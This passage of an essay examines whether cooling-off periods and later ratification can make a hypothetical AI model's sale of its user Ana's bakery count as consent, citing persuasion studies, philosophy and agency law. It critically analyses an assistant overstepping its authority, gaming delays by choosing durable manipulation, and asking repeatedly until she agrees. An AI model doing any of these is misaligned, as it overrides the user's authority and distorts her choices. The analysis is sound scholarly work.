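In 2010, Sovern's research assistants telephoned 1,875 American businesses, most of them home improvement contractors, and 200 agreed to answer questions. Of the 155 that gave customers written notice of a right to cancel, 35% said that buyers never cancelled within three days, and another 29% said that fewer than 1% did. Only 3% said that a tenth or more of their buyers cancelled.

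Earlier studies had found much the same. In 1981, the Federal Trade Commission, the main American consumer protection agency, sponsored two surveys. In one, none of the more than 1,400 consumers questioned about the agency's door-to-door sales rule reported having used it to cancel. Most had little reason to, since only 28 buyers said they were less than very satisfied. But most of those 28 did nothing about it, and about a quarter of those who did nothing said they had not wanted to offend the salesperson.

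Low use could mean that the right to cancel already makes sellers behave better, so buyers seldom need it. In an interview for Marketplace's *Cooling off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024), Sovern acknowledged that businesses might be offering better deals because customers can back out. In Inderst and Ottaviani's model in *Sales Talk, Cancellation Terms, and the Role of Consumer Protection* (2009), a seller's advice becomes more credible when buyers can cancel on favourable terms, probably because the seller gains less from talking someone into an unsuitable product if the buyer can return it. But in his 2014 article, Sovern doubts that such rare cancellations deter unscrupulous merchants.

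Buyers' ignorance of the right explains at least some of its low use. Among sellers who gave only written notice, 53% said that buyers never cancelled, compared with 27% of those who also told buyers about the right in person. The two groups of sellers may differ in other ways, but one respondent admitted avoiding the subject because "psychologically you may induce a cancellation". The survey also relied on sellers' own estimates, and sellers with the worst sales methods may have declined to take part. The true cancellation rate is therefore uncertain, but it would have to be many times higher than reported for cancellation to be common.

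Lengthening the period does not make people aware of it. The European Union's *Directive 2011/83/EU* (2011) gives consumers 14 days to withdraw, without giving a reason, from a contract made at a distance or away from the trader's premises. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2017)259* (2017) reported that consumers and traders often did not know the directive's rules, and that for some mixed contracts they struggled to tell when the 14 days began. The European consumer organization BEUC (2016) complained that some traders failed to mention the right, or wrongly told buyers of physical goods that the period began with the order. The assistant should therefore not be responsible for counting Ana's 14 days or deciding how to remind her of them.

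An Australian study gives some support to asking people again whether they consent. Harrison reports in *Cooling-off periods for consumers don’t work* that customers with a cooling-off period did not change their minds even when they considered the alternative better. Around 30% responded only when the seller contacted them and asked whether they still wanted to opt in. A rule that treats silence as agreement would have counted these people as willing.

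### Why people keep what they already have

Customers who know about their right to cancel may still not want to use it, because having a thing makes people value it more, which economists call the endowment effect. In an experiment, the economist Jack Knetsch gave some participants a coffee mug and others a candy bar, without letting them choose. When he offered them a swap, 89% of those with mugs and 90% of those with candy bars refused. If owning the item hadn't affected their preferences, far more people in one group or the other would have traded.

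People can show the effect without having the thing itself. Sovern cites a study in which holding a coupon for one of several options made people prefer that option. Other experiments found that people underestimate how attached they will become. Richard Thaler, another economist, applied the idea to two-week trials with a money-back guarantee. Before the trial, a customer thinks the most she can lose is the trouble of returning the product, but two weeks later, returning it means giving up something she regards as hers.

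People also tend to leave things as they are, and once they have decided, they become more confident in the decision and discount evidence against it. And they overestimate how likely they are to cancel later. A right to cancel can therefore make them less careful about agreeing, because they are counting on a second decision that they will probably never make.

If the assistant waits before signing, some of this inertia favours Ana keeping the bakery. She still owns it, so selling feels like the loss, whereas after the assistant signs, the bakery is all but sold and cancelling feels like giving up the sale price. Requiring a second approval would strengthen this advantage, since she would keep the bakery if she did nothing. Like the people with coupons, though, she may become attached to money she does not yet have. The delay could also make her reject a good sale, but she can sell later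 if she was too cautious, whereas she can't count on buying the premises back.

### Waiting for a handgun

The strongest evidence that a delay can prevent harm comes from gun laws. Some American states make handgun buyers wait before they receive the gun. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, estimated the effect of every change in these state policies since 1970 and found that waiting periods reduced gun homicides by roughly 17% and gun suicides by up to 11%. MinnPost's *Study finds that waiting periods for gun purchases save lives* (2017) reports their estimate that the existing laws prevent 750 gun homicides each year and that similar laws in all states would prevent another 910.

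States that adopt waiting periods may differ in other ways from states that don't, so Luca and colleagues also studied a federally imposed delay. As MSN explained, the Brady Act required states to run background checks and impose a wait of a few days between 1994 and 1998, but some states were exempt. They compared the two groups and again found large reductions in gun violence, which makes it less likely that local politics explains the result. However, the Act introduced background checks along with the wait, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the delay.

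Gun buyers can benefit from the wait without reading a notice or cancelling anything, and perhaps without changing their minds about buying. Someone who wants a gun during a violent quarrel may collect it a week later, when the quarrel is over, and never fire it at anyone. The delay keeps the gun out of reach during the worst few days. Ana's wait can't help her in this way, because she may regret the sale itself. If she still says yes on day 14, the delay has only postponed the loss.

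### How long does AI persuasion last?

Cooling-off laws assume that the seller's influence wears off within days. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how long an AI's influence lasts. They had AI systems and human persuaders argue for positions on British policy in written conversations lasting a median of 14 minutes. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

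In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 of the participants rated their attitudes again. The AI's effect, measured against a chat about a non-political topic, had fallen from 12.9 points on a 100-point scale to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. In a separate experiment, an AI had persuaded people to give more of a £1 bonus to charity, but about four and a half months later the researchers detected no effect on a new decision to donate.

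So most of the influence fades, but a two-week delay is far shorter than ten months. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and other colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remained after one month. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) followed people for two months and reported that AI dialogues durably reduced their belief in conspiracy theories.

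Studies with a two-week follow-up found even less decline:

- *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) used an AI conversation to make people more aware of the limits of their knowledge. Among 400 participants, the effect after 14 days was practically identical to the effect immediately afterwards.
- *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) tested chatbots that argued from different moral theories. A shift towards judging acts by duties weakened over two weeks but did not disappear, while a shift towards judging them by their consequences showed no significant decline.
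- *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) measured how far moral judgments moved in the chatbot's intended direction. Its index rose from 0.087 after the conversation to 0.158 two weeks later. It rose in the control condition too, from −0.020 to 0.030, and fewer than fifty people took part in the follow-up.

A fourteen-day wait would not have removed any of these effects. Their persistence doesn't show that anything went wrong, because the effects of good arguments should last too. If the assistant showed Ana that her rent was about to double, she would still believe it two weeks later and would be right to. A delay removes influence that fades quickly, whether or not it was honest. There is less evidence about how long dishonest influence lasts. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) studied manipulative AI dialogues with 1,035 people but measured their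 beliefs only immediately afterwards.

These results are also mostly about attitudes, whereas consent is an act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that the conversations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. Giving people information about an issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the worst way to get them to sign a petition. Ana could lose her enthusiasm for selling and still approve the sale, perhaps because she had already told her family.

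### A delay selects for influence that lasts

A simple model shows what follows if part of an influence fades and part remains. Let a 100-point scale measure how inclined Ana is to sell. A conversation shifts her by S points, of which F points last indefinitely and the rest loses half its size every H days. After t days, the remaining shift is

I(t) = F + (S − F) × 2^(−t/H).

For example, a 20-point shift might have a lasting floor of 8 points, with the other 12 fading at a half-life of 7 days. Those 12 points become 6 after one week and 3 after two, so the total shift on day 14 is 11 points.

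Whether this changes her answer depends on how close she was to agreeing without the assistant. Suppose she would have been at 45 without it and approves the sale at 55 or above, so the conversation must add at least 10 points. On day 14 she is at 56 and still says yes. She would start to say no after about 18 days, so a two-week delay is too short but a three-week delay would work. If she had needed only 7 points, no delay would be long enough.

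The numbers are invented, although the floor is roughly in line with the one-month result for GPT-4o. In the ten-month result, only 14% of the effect was left, which suggests that the apparent floor at one month may be part of a slow decline. That possibility matters little for a two-week delay, and few people would accept a ten-month one. When a US law in the 1970s made home buyers wait at least twelve days between receiving certain disclosures and closing the purchase, angry consumers mobbed a senator at a football game. Waiting separately for each decision would also add up.

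Now suppose the assistant is an optimizer that gains from Ana's approval and can choose between two ways of influencing her. It could describe a year of travel just after the oven has broken down, which shifts her by 30 points, only 5 of which last. Or it could gradually get her to think of herself as someone who has outgrown the bakery, which shifts her by only 15 points, 12 of which last. The half-life is again 7 days.

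| Days after the influence | Travel: 30-point shift, floor of 5 | Self-image: 15-point shift, floor of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 15 |
| 7 | 17.5 | 13.5 |
| 14 | 11.25 | 12.75 |
| 28 | 6.56 | 12.19 |
| Eventually | 5 | 12 |

With no delay, the optimizer chooses the travel story. With a 14-day delay, it chooses to change her self-image, because 12.75 is more than 11.25. The choice switches at a delay of about eleven and a half days. A delay that the optimizer knows about therefore favours influence that lasts. The optimizer needn't understand why this works. If training rewards approvals that survive two weeks, it will reinforce whatever ways of talking to people produce those approvals.

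The delay still helps, because it cuts the influence on Ana's decision from 30 points to 12.75. But it also leaves her with a lasting shift of 12 points instead of 5, which will affect her later decisions. A delay that the optimizer had not accounted for would work better, because the optimizer would have chosen the travel story, whose influence falls to 11.25 points by day 14. This advantage would disappear once the optimizer learned to account for delays.

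### If the assistant stays in contact

The table assumes that the assistant influences Ana once and then leaves her alone. Supporters of door-to-door cooling-off laws assumed the same about salesmen. Sovern quotes a supporter who wrote in 1968 that "decompression" would normally occur "soon after the salesman departs". But Ana's assistant runs the bakery during the two weeks and talks with her every day.

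In the earlier example of a 20-point shift with a floor of 8, the assistant might also talk to Ana each week and add 5 points to the part that fades. After a week, that part has fallen from 12 points to 6, and the conversation raises it to 11. On day 14 it has fallen to 5.5, and a second conversation raises it to 10.5. If Ana makes her final decision immediately afterwards, the total shift is 18.5 points, so the delay has removed almost none of the influence. The shift would have been 11 points if the assistant had left her alone. The assistant also has less reason to prefer the durable approach, because it can tell the travel story again on the last morning.

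Researchers have not yet established how much repeated conversations add to persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues call for studies that test whether repetition sustains or compounds its effects. Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) published a dataset, *Talk2AI*, that could help. They had 770 Italian adults discuss the same topic with the same AI model each week for four weeks, and participants reported how much each conversation changed their opinions.

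Telling the assistant not to persuade Ana during the wait may not stop it from influencing her. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), conversations with language models shifted people's opinions compared with a control group even when the models had no instructions to persuade. The assistant also couldn't easily avoid the subject, because a report that the mill has delivered late again is also a reason to sell. The assistant chooses when to mention the late delivery and what to mention with it.

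Continued contact also weakens the other benefits of waiting. The assistant handles much of the information that reaches Ana, and she may come to consult it too. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that people who shared their emotions with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a human for later emotional conversations. They chose right after the conversation, so the preference may not last. But if Ana comes to prefer talking to the assistant, she may spend the two weeks discussing the sale with the party that proposed it.

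Limiting the length and speed of the assistant's messages might help more than telling it to be neutral. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted some AI persuaders to about 50 words per message and a human writing speed, their effect fell by 4.2 points, to about the level of expert debaters the researchers had coached. Those debaters still shifted people by nearly 10 points, so the limits would weaken the assistant's influence but not end it.

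For the temporary part of its influence to fade, the assistant would have to stop talking to Ana about the bakery altogether, and someone else would have to run the bakery with her. She would also need to hear about the sale from people who do not rely on the assistant for their facts.

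## Can approval given afterwards count as consent?

Ratification, unlike a decision at the end of a waiting period, can draw on Ana's experience of life without a bakery. Suppose the assistant took "reorganize" to include the premises and sold them in March without asking her. A year later it asks what she thinks, and she says she is fine with it. Her answer might do any of four things:

- It might make the March sale permissible, as if she had agreed beforehand.
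- It might waive her complaint, so that she can no longer demand compensation.
- It might be evidence that she would have agreed in March if the assistant had asked.
- It might authorize keeping the result, so that the buyer stays and Ana spends the money.

Later approval can have one of these effects without the others. If undoing the sale would bankrupt the buyer, Ana may let it stand and still demand compensation because nobody asked her. A record marked only "approved" would not show whether she had also waived her complaint. Later approval can waive a complaint and authorize keeping the result. It is sometimes evidence of what a person would have said earlier, though poor evidence when the act has changed her. It cannot make the earlier act permissible, and an AI would need that effect to justify acting first and asking later.

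### Too late to permit the sale

Consent can permit an act only if it exists at the time of the act. Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, uses an example from the philosopher Tziporah Kasachkoff. If someone steals your property, your later approval does not turn the theft into borrowing. Gunderson adds that rights would protect people very little if everyone had to wait to see whether consent came later.

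The most thorough reply is Chwang's *A Defense of Subsequent Consent* (2009), which argues that each objection to later consent applies equally to prior consent. Van De Veer, in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent* (1979), had found it "surpassingly mysterious" how a later consent could remove a right the person still held at the time of the act. He later added that lightning might kill the person before she could approve, which would make the morality of the act depend on chance.

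Chwang answers that we can judge an act either by its outcome or by what the agent could reasonably expect. If we judge by outcome, prior consent depends on luck too, since a meddler might trick a surgeon into believing that a patient agreed when she had refused. If we judge by reasonable expectation, the surgeon did nothing wrong, but neither did someone who had excellent reason to expect later approval and didn't get it because of the lightning. He sees nothing strange in a present power that depends on a future event. For example, a borrower can get a loan today because of the repayments he will make later.

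The two cases are less alike than this suggests. The deceived surgeon deserves no blame, but she still lacked permission, and the operation wronged her patient, who had refused it. Chwang himself accepts that, if we judge by expectations, consent strictly conveys no power and the authority comes from a justified expectation of consent. At the bakery, the assistant's authority would then come from its forecast of Ana's answer rather than from her answer. If Ana agreed in February, her accountant can call her in March to confirm it, but nobody can check in March what she will say a year later. The assistant also has that year to influence her answer.

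The assistant could permissibly sell only if the consent record Rₜ contained a valid entry for the sale on the day it signed. Ratification adds an entry a year later, but it doesn't change what the record contained on that day.

The same is true when the person later objects. In an example from John Stuart Mill, an officer seizes a man who is about to cross an unsafe bridge, because there is no time to warn him. According to the Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*, if the man condemns the rescue afterwards, it was still justified provided that nobody knew at the time that he would object, but his objection makes any further interference wrong.

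### Gladness and giving up a complaint

Chwang is much more convincing about complaints. He thinks both defenders and critics of later consent confused it with gratitude. In Van De Veer's example, a gang knocks a man out, which keeps him off a plane that later explodes. The man is glad it happened but may still want compensation. In Chwang's example, a prankster throws someone's bag into a river, and neither of them knows that a poisonous scorpion has just crawled into the bag. The owner can be glad of the outcome and still ask the prankster to pay for the bag.

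People can also give up a complaint about something they never wanted. A graduate student cited a draft of Chwang's paper and then asked for permission. Chwang had no desire to see the draft cited, but he didn't mind, and said so. On his account, consent before or after an act requires only that the person not mind it, in the practical sense that she gives up her right to press charges or demand compensation.

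Gunderson would call this something closer to forgiveness or approval. Chwang also suggests forgiveness as a possible name, although he is unsure whether someone can forgive his brother for a betrayal and still sue him. Both allow that a person can let a matter go afterwards, but they disagree about whether that should be called consent and whether it can apply retroactively to the act.

The assistant would therefore learn little about Ana's complaint by asking whether she is happy with the outcome. *Transforming Others* (Howard 2015) describes a parent who gambles a child's modest college fund on slot machines and quadruples it. The child may be happy to have the money without thinking the parent was justified. Ana may likewise enjoy her free mornings and still object that she heard about the sale from the buyer. She waives the complaint only if she knows she could demand something and decides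 not to. Even then, she waives only her own complaint. The bakers keep theirs about their jobs, and the assistant gains no authority to sell anything else.

### Dworkin's wager

The case for acting on expected approval comes from the literature on paternalism. In *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin roughly defines it as interfering with someone's liberty for reasons that concern only that person's own good. He begins with children. They lack some of the capacities needed for fully rational decisions, and the dangers they face are real and permanent, so parents may and sometimes must restrict them. Dworkin describes this as a wager that the child will later recognize the wisdom of the restrictions, and he emphasizes "future-oriented consent", meaning what the child will come to welcome.

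He introduces the wager as a limit on parental power. Parents have this power because the child is immature, and the prospect of the child's later agreement narrows what they may do with it. He does not claim in this passage that the prospect of agreement gives such power to someone who lacks it. Ana is a competent adult, and whatever authority the assistant has over her bakery came from her.

For adults, Dworkin relies on other kinds of agreement. Odysseus tells his men to tie him to the mast and ignore his later orders, and they may do so because he consented beforehand. Where nobody has consented to a particular measure, Dworkin asks what restrictions fully rational people would accept as a kind of insurance against their own weaknesses. He thinks they would want protection from far-reaching, dangerous and irreversible decisions, and he suggests an enforced waiting period for suicide.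 This argument supports holding back the sale of Ana's premises even if she has asked for it, but it doesn't support an assistant selling them in the hope that she will approve afterwards.

Rosemary Carter's *Justifying Paternalism* (1977) developed Dworkin's brief suggestion into a full theory. On her theory, consent justifies paternalistic interference whether it comes before or after. It is also enough that the person is disposed to consent once asked or given a relevant piece of information. In her earlier thesis, *A justification of paternalism* (1974), Carter excludes consent that someone gained by "warping" the person's preferences, or that depends on missing information or a logical error.

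Under Carter's disposition clause, someone who never approves may still count as consenting because a fact she never heard would have persuaded her, which is hypothetical consent again. The exception for warping then has to exclude every approval that the interference itself produced. Applying it requires knowing what the person's preferences would have been without the interference. That is easy enough when an officer has held a man back from a bridge for half a minute, but very hard when an assistant has talked with Ana every day for a year.

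### When the act produces its own approval

John Rawls raised this difficulty in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). As Howard retells his example, a psychiatrist considers a treatment, such as shock therapy, that will make a patient give up one philosophical belief for another. Afterwards the patient will conscientiously endorse both the new belief and the treatment. Rawls thinks this later endorsement makes no difference to whether the psychiatrist may go ahead. Carter reports Rawls's view that paternalism has to fit the person's own permanent aims and preferences or, if nobody knows these, the primary goods, which are worth having whatever else one wants.

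Howard objects that the psychiatrist, asked why he may give the treatment, says the patient will be glad of it, but asked why she will be glad, can only say that he will have treated her. This explains what will cause her approval but does not justify the treatment. Howard also repeats a supposedly true story about an old clown of the Fratellini family who blessed his father on French television for breaking the clown's legs in childhood so that he would walk comically.

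She nevertheless thinks Rawls reaches his conclusion too quickly. Piano lessons also produce the attitude that later endorses them, and few people object to them for that reason. The grown child's reasons for valuing music remain valid whatever first caused her to hold them. Chwang excludes approval produced by processes that bypass a person's rational faculties, such as brainwashing, and admits that he leaves the details vague. This would not exclude approval produced by careful persuasion. If the assistant spent the year telling Ana true things about tired bakers and happy retirements, her reason would be fully engaged, even though the assistant had chosen each remark for its effect on her.

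In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines that someone injects you with an addictive drug and gives you a lifetime supply. You will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, though taking it is neither pleasant nor painful. You will satisfy a strong desire every day, but you probably would not want the first injection. Parfit used the example against theories that measure how well a life goes by its total of satisfied desire. It is an equally strong objection to adding up approvals, because an act can be approved of for satisfying a desire that the act itself created.

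Howard's remedy is to look at the person's attitudes in every relevant possible future, including those in which nobody acted. The sale either happens or doesn't, and the person may approve or disapprove of it in each case, so there are four combinations.

| A year after a sale, Ana… | A year after no sale, Ana… | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| is glad of the sale | wishes the assistant had sold | She favours selling from either position, which is some evidence for it |
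| is glad of the sale | is glad to have kept the bakery | Each life has produced its own approval, so neither tells us much |
| regrets the sale | is glad to have kept the bakery | She opposes selling from either position |
| regrets the sale | wishes the assistant had sold | She is disappointed either way |

Ratification fills in only the left-hand column, because Ana lives only one of the two lives. A sincere yes could belong to either of the top two rows. The clown presumably belongs in the second row, since he would also have been glad of sound legs if he had had them. Even the top row is good evidence only if the assistant has not been recommending a sale to Ana in both futures.

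### Reasonable gladness can mislead too

Elizabeth Harman (2009) argues in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* that excluding manipulated and misinformed approval doesn't solve the problem. She begins with a harmless case in which she is choosing one evening between working on her paper and going to a film. She sees that she will be glad tomorrow if she works, and concludes that she should. She then excludes cases in which the later gladness would be unreasonable or rest on misleading evidence, such as when a drug makes someone delighted with choices that are ruining her.

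A person can foresee that she will reasonably approve of a decision and still have good reason not to make it. A fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby can predict that she will love the child and be glad she had it. That later preference will be reasonable and well informed, but she should still wait. The preference will be reasonable because it rests on love for a particular child, and before she conceives there is no such child for her to love.

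The principle Harman calls Reflection for Desires fails here. According to this principle, if you reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, and expect to be in no worse a position to judge then, you should have that preference now. A similar principle may well hold for beliefs, because they always aim at the truth, which doesn't change. But what it is reasonable for a person to want changes as she comes to love different people and as she herself changes.

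Harman's other main example is more contested. Parents who do not give a deaf baby a cochlear implant can expect to love the deaf adult he becomes and to be glad of their choice, yet Harman thinks they should choose the implant. Howard does not accept that being deaf is worse than hearing, but she agrees that the parents' reasoning is faulty, because they could also predict that they would be glad if they chose the implant.

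Suppose Ana moves to the coast after the sale and falls in love with someone there. A year later she does not want the sale undone, and nobody has deceived or steered her. Selling may still have been a mistake, given everything she cared about in March. Her approval is then a valid waiver but very weak evidence of what she would have said if asked beforehand. Later approval is better evidence about small acts that leave a person much as she was. If Ana likes the new flour after a month, she would probably have agreed to try it, and Harman thinks that expected gladness is usually a fair sign of what to do. Harman leaves open whether people should act when they would reasonably be glad to have done so and would also reasonably regret not having done so, which is the case in the top row of the table.

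### May the robot act for the confused golem?

Demski's confused golem hates its life without realizing it. If it thought about the question for long enough, it might conclude that it would rather not exist, but it is far from reaching that conclusion. Demski would not want the robot to kill it. But if later approval can justify an earlier act, a robot that was certain the golem would eventually reach this conclusion might claim to have its consent already.

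The claim that later approval counts as consent fails here because a dead golem cannot approve of anything. Van De Veer worried about lightning striking before consent could arrive, but in this case the robot itself would prevent consent by killing the golem. Chwang's test of reasonable expectation does not help either, since the robot can be sure that no approval will follow. The robot can appeal only to what the golem would have said if it had lived and gone on thinking.

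Suppose instead that the golem works in a quarry that it hates but believes it loves, and that the robot could seal the quarry for good. The golem now refuses, but the robot knows that in ten years it will want the quarry sealed, whether or not the robot has acted by then. This is close to the strongest possible case for predicted ratification, because the approval is certain and the act does not cause it. Even so, the golem does not yet hold the view it will hold in ten years. In a related debate, Sun (2025), in *Can Consent be Irrevocable?*, doubts that later consent can keep a permission valid when the person has tried to revoke it. An expected change of mind seems even weaker grounds for overriding a refusal from someone who never agreed.

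The robot can also obtain real consent by waiting until the golem reaches its conclusion. The golem would then be miserable for ten years, which anyone who thinks that only suffering matters will find absurd. A consent-based objective requires the wait by design, because a rule that let machines act on agreement they predict would also apply to machines that predict wrongly, and the golem could not tell which kind it was dealing with.

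Mill's bridge case is different because the officer has no time to ask, the man has not refused, and he can still decide to cross once he knows about the danger. His expected approval provides some justification because the officer has no better guide to his wishes. Chwang hopes that expected approval can also justify medical research in emergencies, when doctors cannot ask patients first. At the bakery, it would allow the assistant to turn off an oven while Ana sleeps or hold a suspicious payment until morning. In both cases Ana can still make the decision herself when she wakes, which she could not do if the assistant had sold the premises.

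### The conditions that agency law sets

The law has detailed rules for when later approval counts. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential statement of American common law, devotes its fourth chapter to this kind of approval, called ratification. If someone acts without authority on behalf of another person, the principal, and the principal later ratifies the act, it has the same legal effects as if it had been authorized.

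Ana's later approval changes legal relations, although it resembles permission granted retroactively. It binds her and the buyer to each other, and whoever acted for her is normally no longer liable to her for exceeding his authority. The Restatement does not treat a computer program as an agent, so its rules fit the assistant only by analogy.

A ratification does not bind a principal who, without realising it, lacked material facts about the original act. For the sale of Ana's premises, those facts would include the price, the terms and any higher offer that the assistant turned down. She needs to get these from someone other than the assistant, such as a valuer or the buyer's lawyer. If she approves the sale knowing that she has not seen the file, she takes the risk. The rule covers only facts about the deal, so she does not have to know how the sale will affect her life, even though that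 was the reason for asking her a year later.

A ratification has no effect in favour of a person who caused it by misrepresentation, duress or other conduct that would make a contract voidable. If the assistant falsely tells Ana that the buyer will sue her unless she approves, the company behind the assistant cannot rely on her approval. Months of accurate and friendly remarks about retirement are neither misrepresentation nor duress. Undue influence comes closer, because it covers people who exploit a relationship of trust, but a court would have to find that several hundred pleasant conversations amounted to exploitation.

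The *timeliness* condition mostly protects the other party. Ana must ratify before the buyer withdraws and before circumstances change so much that it would be unfair to hold him to the contract. If the building burns down first, she can't bind him by approving the sale afterwards. She isn't guaranteed any minimum time to think. If she takes a year to judge the sale, knowing about it and living on the proceeds without objecting, her conduct may itself amount to ratification.

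A principal must also ratify the whole transaction or none of it. Ana cannot keep the price and reject a promise the assistant made to the buyer, so the assistant could hide a term she would refuse inside a sale she would accept.

Another rule worth copying is that ratification does not protect the agent against a principal who ratifies to avoid a loss. If Ana lets the sale stand only because she cannot afford a lawsuit with the buyer, she keeps her claim against whoever sold without authority. Her consent record should likewise have separate entries for keeping the result and waiving the complaint, and neither should follow automatically from the other.

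### What "after reflection" adds

Ana's approval on the morning after the sale might express only shock, so it is better to ask her only after she has had time to reflect. But reflection may not reveal what she wanted all along. If it did, a good enough predictor could have predicted her answer in March.

Joe Carlsmith's essay *On the limits of idealized values* examines a general version of this idea, that a person should value whatever an idealized version of her would value. Carlsmith had treated this view as something like his best guess, but he finds problems of circularity, indeterminacy and passivity in it. He concludes that, without strong empirical assumptions, it probably cannot provide the single authoritative standard its supporters want.

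Indeterminacy is the most serious problem for ratification. The outcome of reflection may depend on where it starts, the order it follows and who, if anyone, guides it. Suppose four things affect Ana's view of the sale. It cleared her debts (+3) and freed her mornings (+2), but she misses her customers (−3) and two of her bakers lost their jobs (−2). She adds these up as they come to mind and stops when the total reaches 4 in either direction, because she then feels settled.

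| Starting inclination | Order in which things come to mind | Running total | Where she ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Debts, mornings | 3, 5 | She ratifies |
| 0 | Customers, bakers | −3, −5 | She refuses |
| 0 | Debts, customers, mornings, bakers | 3, 0, 2, 0 | She stays undecided |
| 1 | Debts | 4 | She ratifies |

The numbers are invented, but nothing in the table depends on a false claim or faulty reasoning. A guide who wants Ana to say yes only has to bring up the debts and the mornings first. If she had to consider all four considerations before deciding, the order would no longer matter in this model, though her starting inclination still would. In real reflection, one thought changes the weight of the next, so after an hour with the two bakers, Ana might not value her free mornings at 2.

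We could say that only calm, informed and balanced reflection counts. Someone then has to decide what counts as balanced and when to stop reflecting. If Ana decides by reflecting, the same question arises about that reflection, which is one way the standard can become circular. If the assistant decides, it comes close to choosing her answer.

Ana may also change her mind after she has ratified. Kasachkoff asked whether there is a limit on how often a later change of mind can revise our judgment of what someone did. Chwang replies that people also waver before an act, and he mentions Joel Feinberg's suggestion that the most voluntary decision should count. But wavering beforehand has to end when the act takes place, while wavering afterwards can go on for the rest of Ana's life. This matters a great deal if the assistant may keep asking until she says yes. If she has a 20% chance of saying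 yes to each request, independently of the others, the chance of at least one yes in ten requests is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Ana, or someone acting for her, should therefore fix the date and the number of requests before the assistant does anything that needs ratifying.

Ana's answer after a year may be better understood as partly a decision. Carlsmith, who worries about passivity, argues that a person cannot forever try to approximate the self she would become, and at some point has to make herself into someone. In March, careful thought might have led Ana to any of several answers, and even an accurate prediction of how she would reach each one could not have made any of them her consent.

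She can still waive her complaint or keep the money, even if another year of thinking would have led her to refuse. People often make binding choices that depend on whom they happened to talk to. The case is different if the assistant arranged those conversations to get that answer, because it has then helped decide a complaint against itself.

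## What do people say when they are asked afterwards?

Doctors and researchers sometimes have to act first and ask later. They may hope for a yes, but unlike Ana's assistant, they do not spend the months in between choosing each remark for its effect on the answer. Their experience is a good guide to how often people approve of what others did to them when nobody is optimizing for that approval.

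### Psychiatric patients and the "thank-you theory"

In some circumstances, psychiatrists can admit and treat people who refuse. In 1975, the American psychiatrist Alan Stone proposed what he called the thank-you theory, which justifies such treatment by the gratitude patients will feel once they recover. It resembles Dworkin's wager on the grown child, except that researchers have gone back to large numbers of patients to find out how often they are grateful.

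*Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* reports on a study in ten European countries. Three months after admission, 847 of the 1,353 involuntary patients interviewed (62.6%) approved of their admission and 506 disapproved. A doctor who had relied on their later approval would have been wrong about more than a third of them. The researchers reached only two thirds of their sample, so the true approval rate could be anywhere from about 42%, if everyone they missed disapproved, to about 75%, if everyone they missed approved. Of those who answered, 152 were still in hospital, and some may have thought that agreeing would help them get out.

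The results vary widely between studies. *Coercion in psychiatric care* cites a review by Katsakou and colleagues in which between 33% and 81% of patients later regarded their admission as justified or their treatment as beneficial. Those are two different judgments. In another study it cites, 51% of committed patients said at follow-up that they had felt violated as a person during their care, as did 38% of voluntary patients.

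The MacArthur Coercion Study in the United States followed patients who at first denied that they needed to be in hospital, and about half of them later changed their minds. *Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization* (Gardner, Lidz and colleagues, 1999) reports this result and adds that coerced patients did not seem grateful even when they had come to think they had needed treatment. In the terms of Ana's consent record, such a patient accepts the result but still has her complaint.

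Approval also depends on what the doctors did. In the European study, 57.7% of patients who had received forced medication approved of their admission, compared with 64.6% of the others, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors. They found no such difference for physical restraint or seclusion, although the estimate for seclusion was very imprecise. Women and people with psychotic disorders were less likely to approve. An average approval rate therefore poorly predicts what a particular person will say.

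Relationships also seem to affect what people say afterwards. *Ethical issues related to restrictive practices for anorexia nervosa in young people* describes many young patients who later express gratitude for compulsory treatment, particularly those with solid relationships with their caregivers and clinicians. Perhaps trusted clinicians use force more carefully and explain it better, but it is also harder to condemn someone you like and still depend on. If Ana had talked with an assistant every day for a year, her affection for it would make her judge it more favorably, whether or not it had treated her well.

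Asking people afterwards can also reveal problems with consent that looked valid at the time. According to *Coercion in psychiatric care*, about a third of patients who receive electroconvulsive therapy feel coerced into it. Even those who were not legally compelled often say they did not freely agree. So it would be worth asking Ana again even about acts she had approved beforehand.

### Who is left to ask?

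Asking patients "once they have recovered" requires someone to decide who has recovered. *The capacity of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder individuals to make autonomous decisions* describes British studies in which Owen and colleagues followed patients who lacked the capacity to make treatment decisions when they entered hospital. Patients who regained capacity within a month generally approved of the decisions psychiatrists had made for them.

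This supports the thank-you theory, but the way psychiatrists judge capacity may bias the evidence towards it. The same review reports that insight was the best indicator of capacity among patients with psychosis, and psychiatrists usually count recognizing one's illness as part of insight. A patient who still denies being ill is therefore more likely to be judged incapable, and also more likely to object to the treatment. If researchers ask only patients who have regained capacity, they will leave out some of the people most likely to object.

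In emergency research, when a patient arrives unconscious and treatment cannot wait, researchers may enrol her in a trial immediately and ask her or her relatives later whether she will stay in it. This is called *deferred consent*. It cannot authorize the treatment she has already had, and mostly settles whether researchers may continue to follow her and use her data. Many patients enrolled this way die before they can answer.

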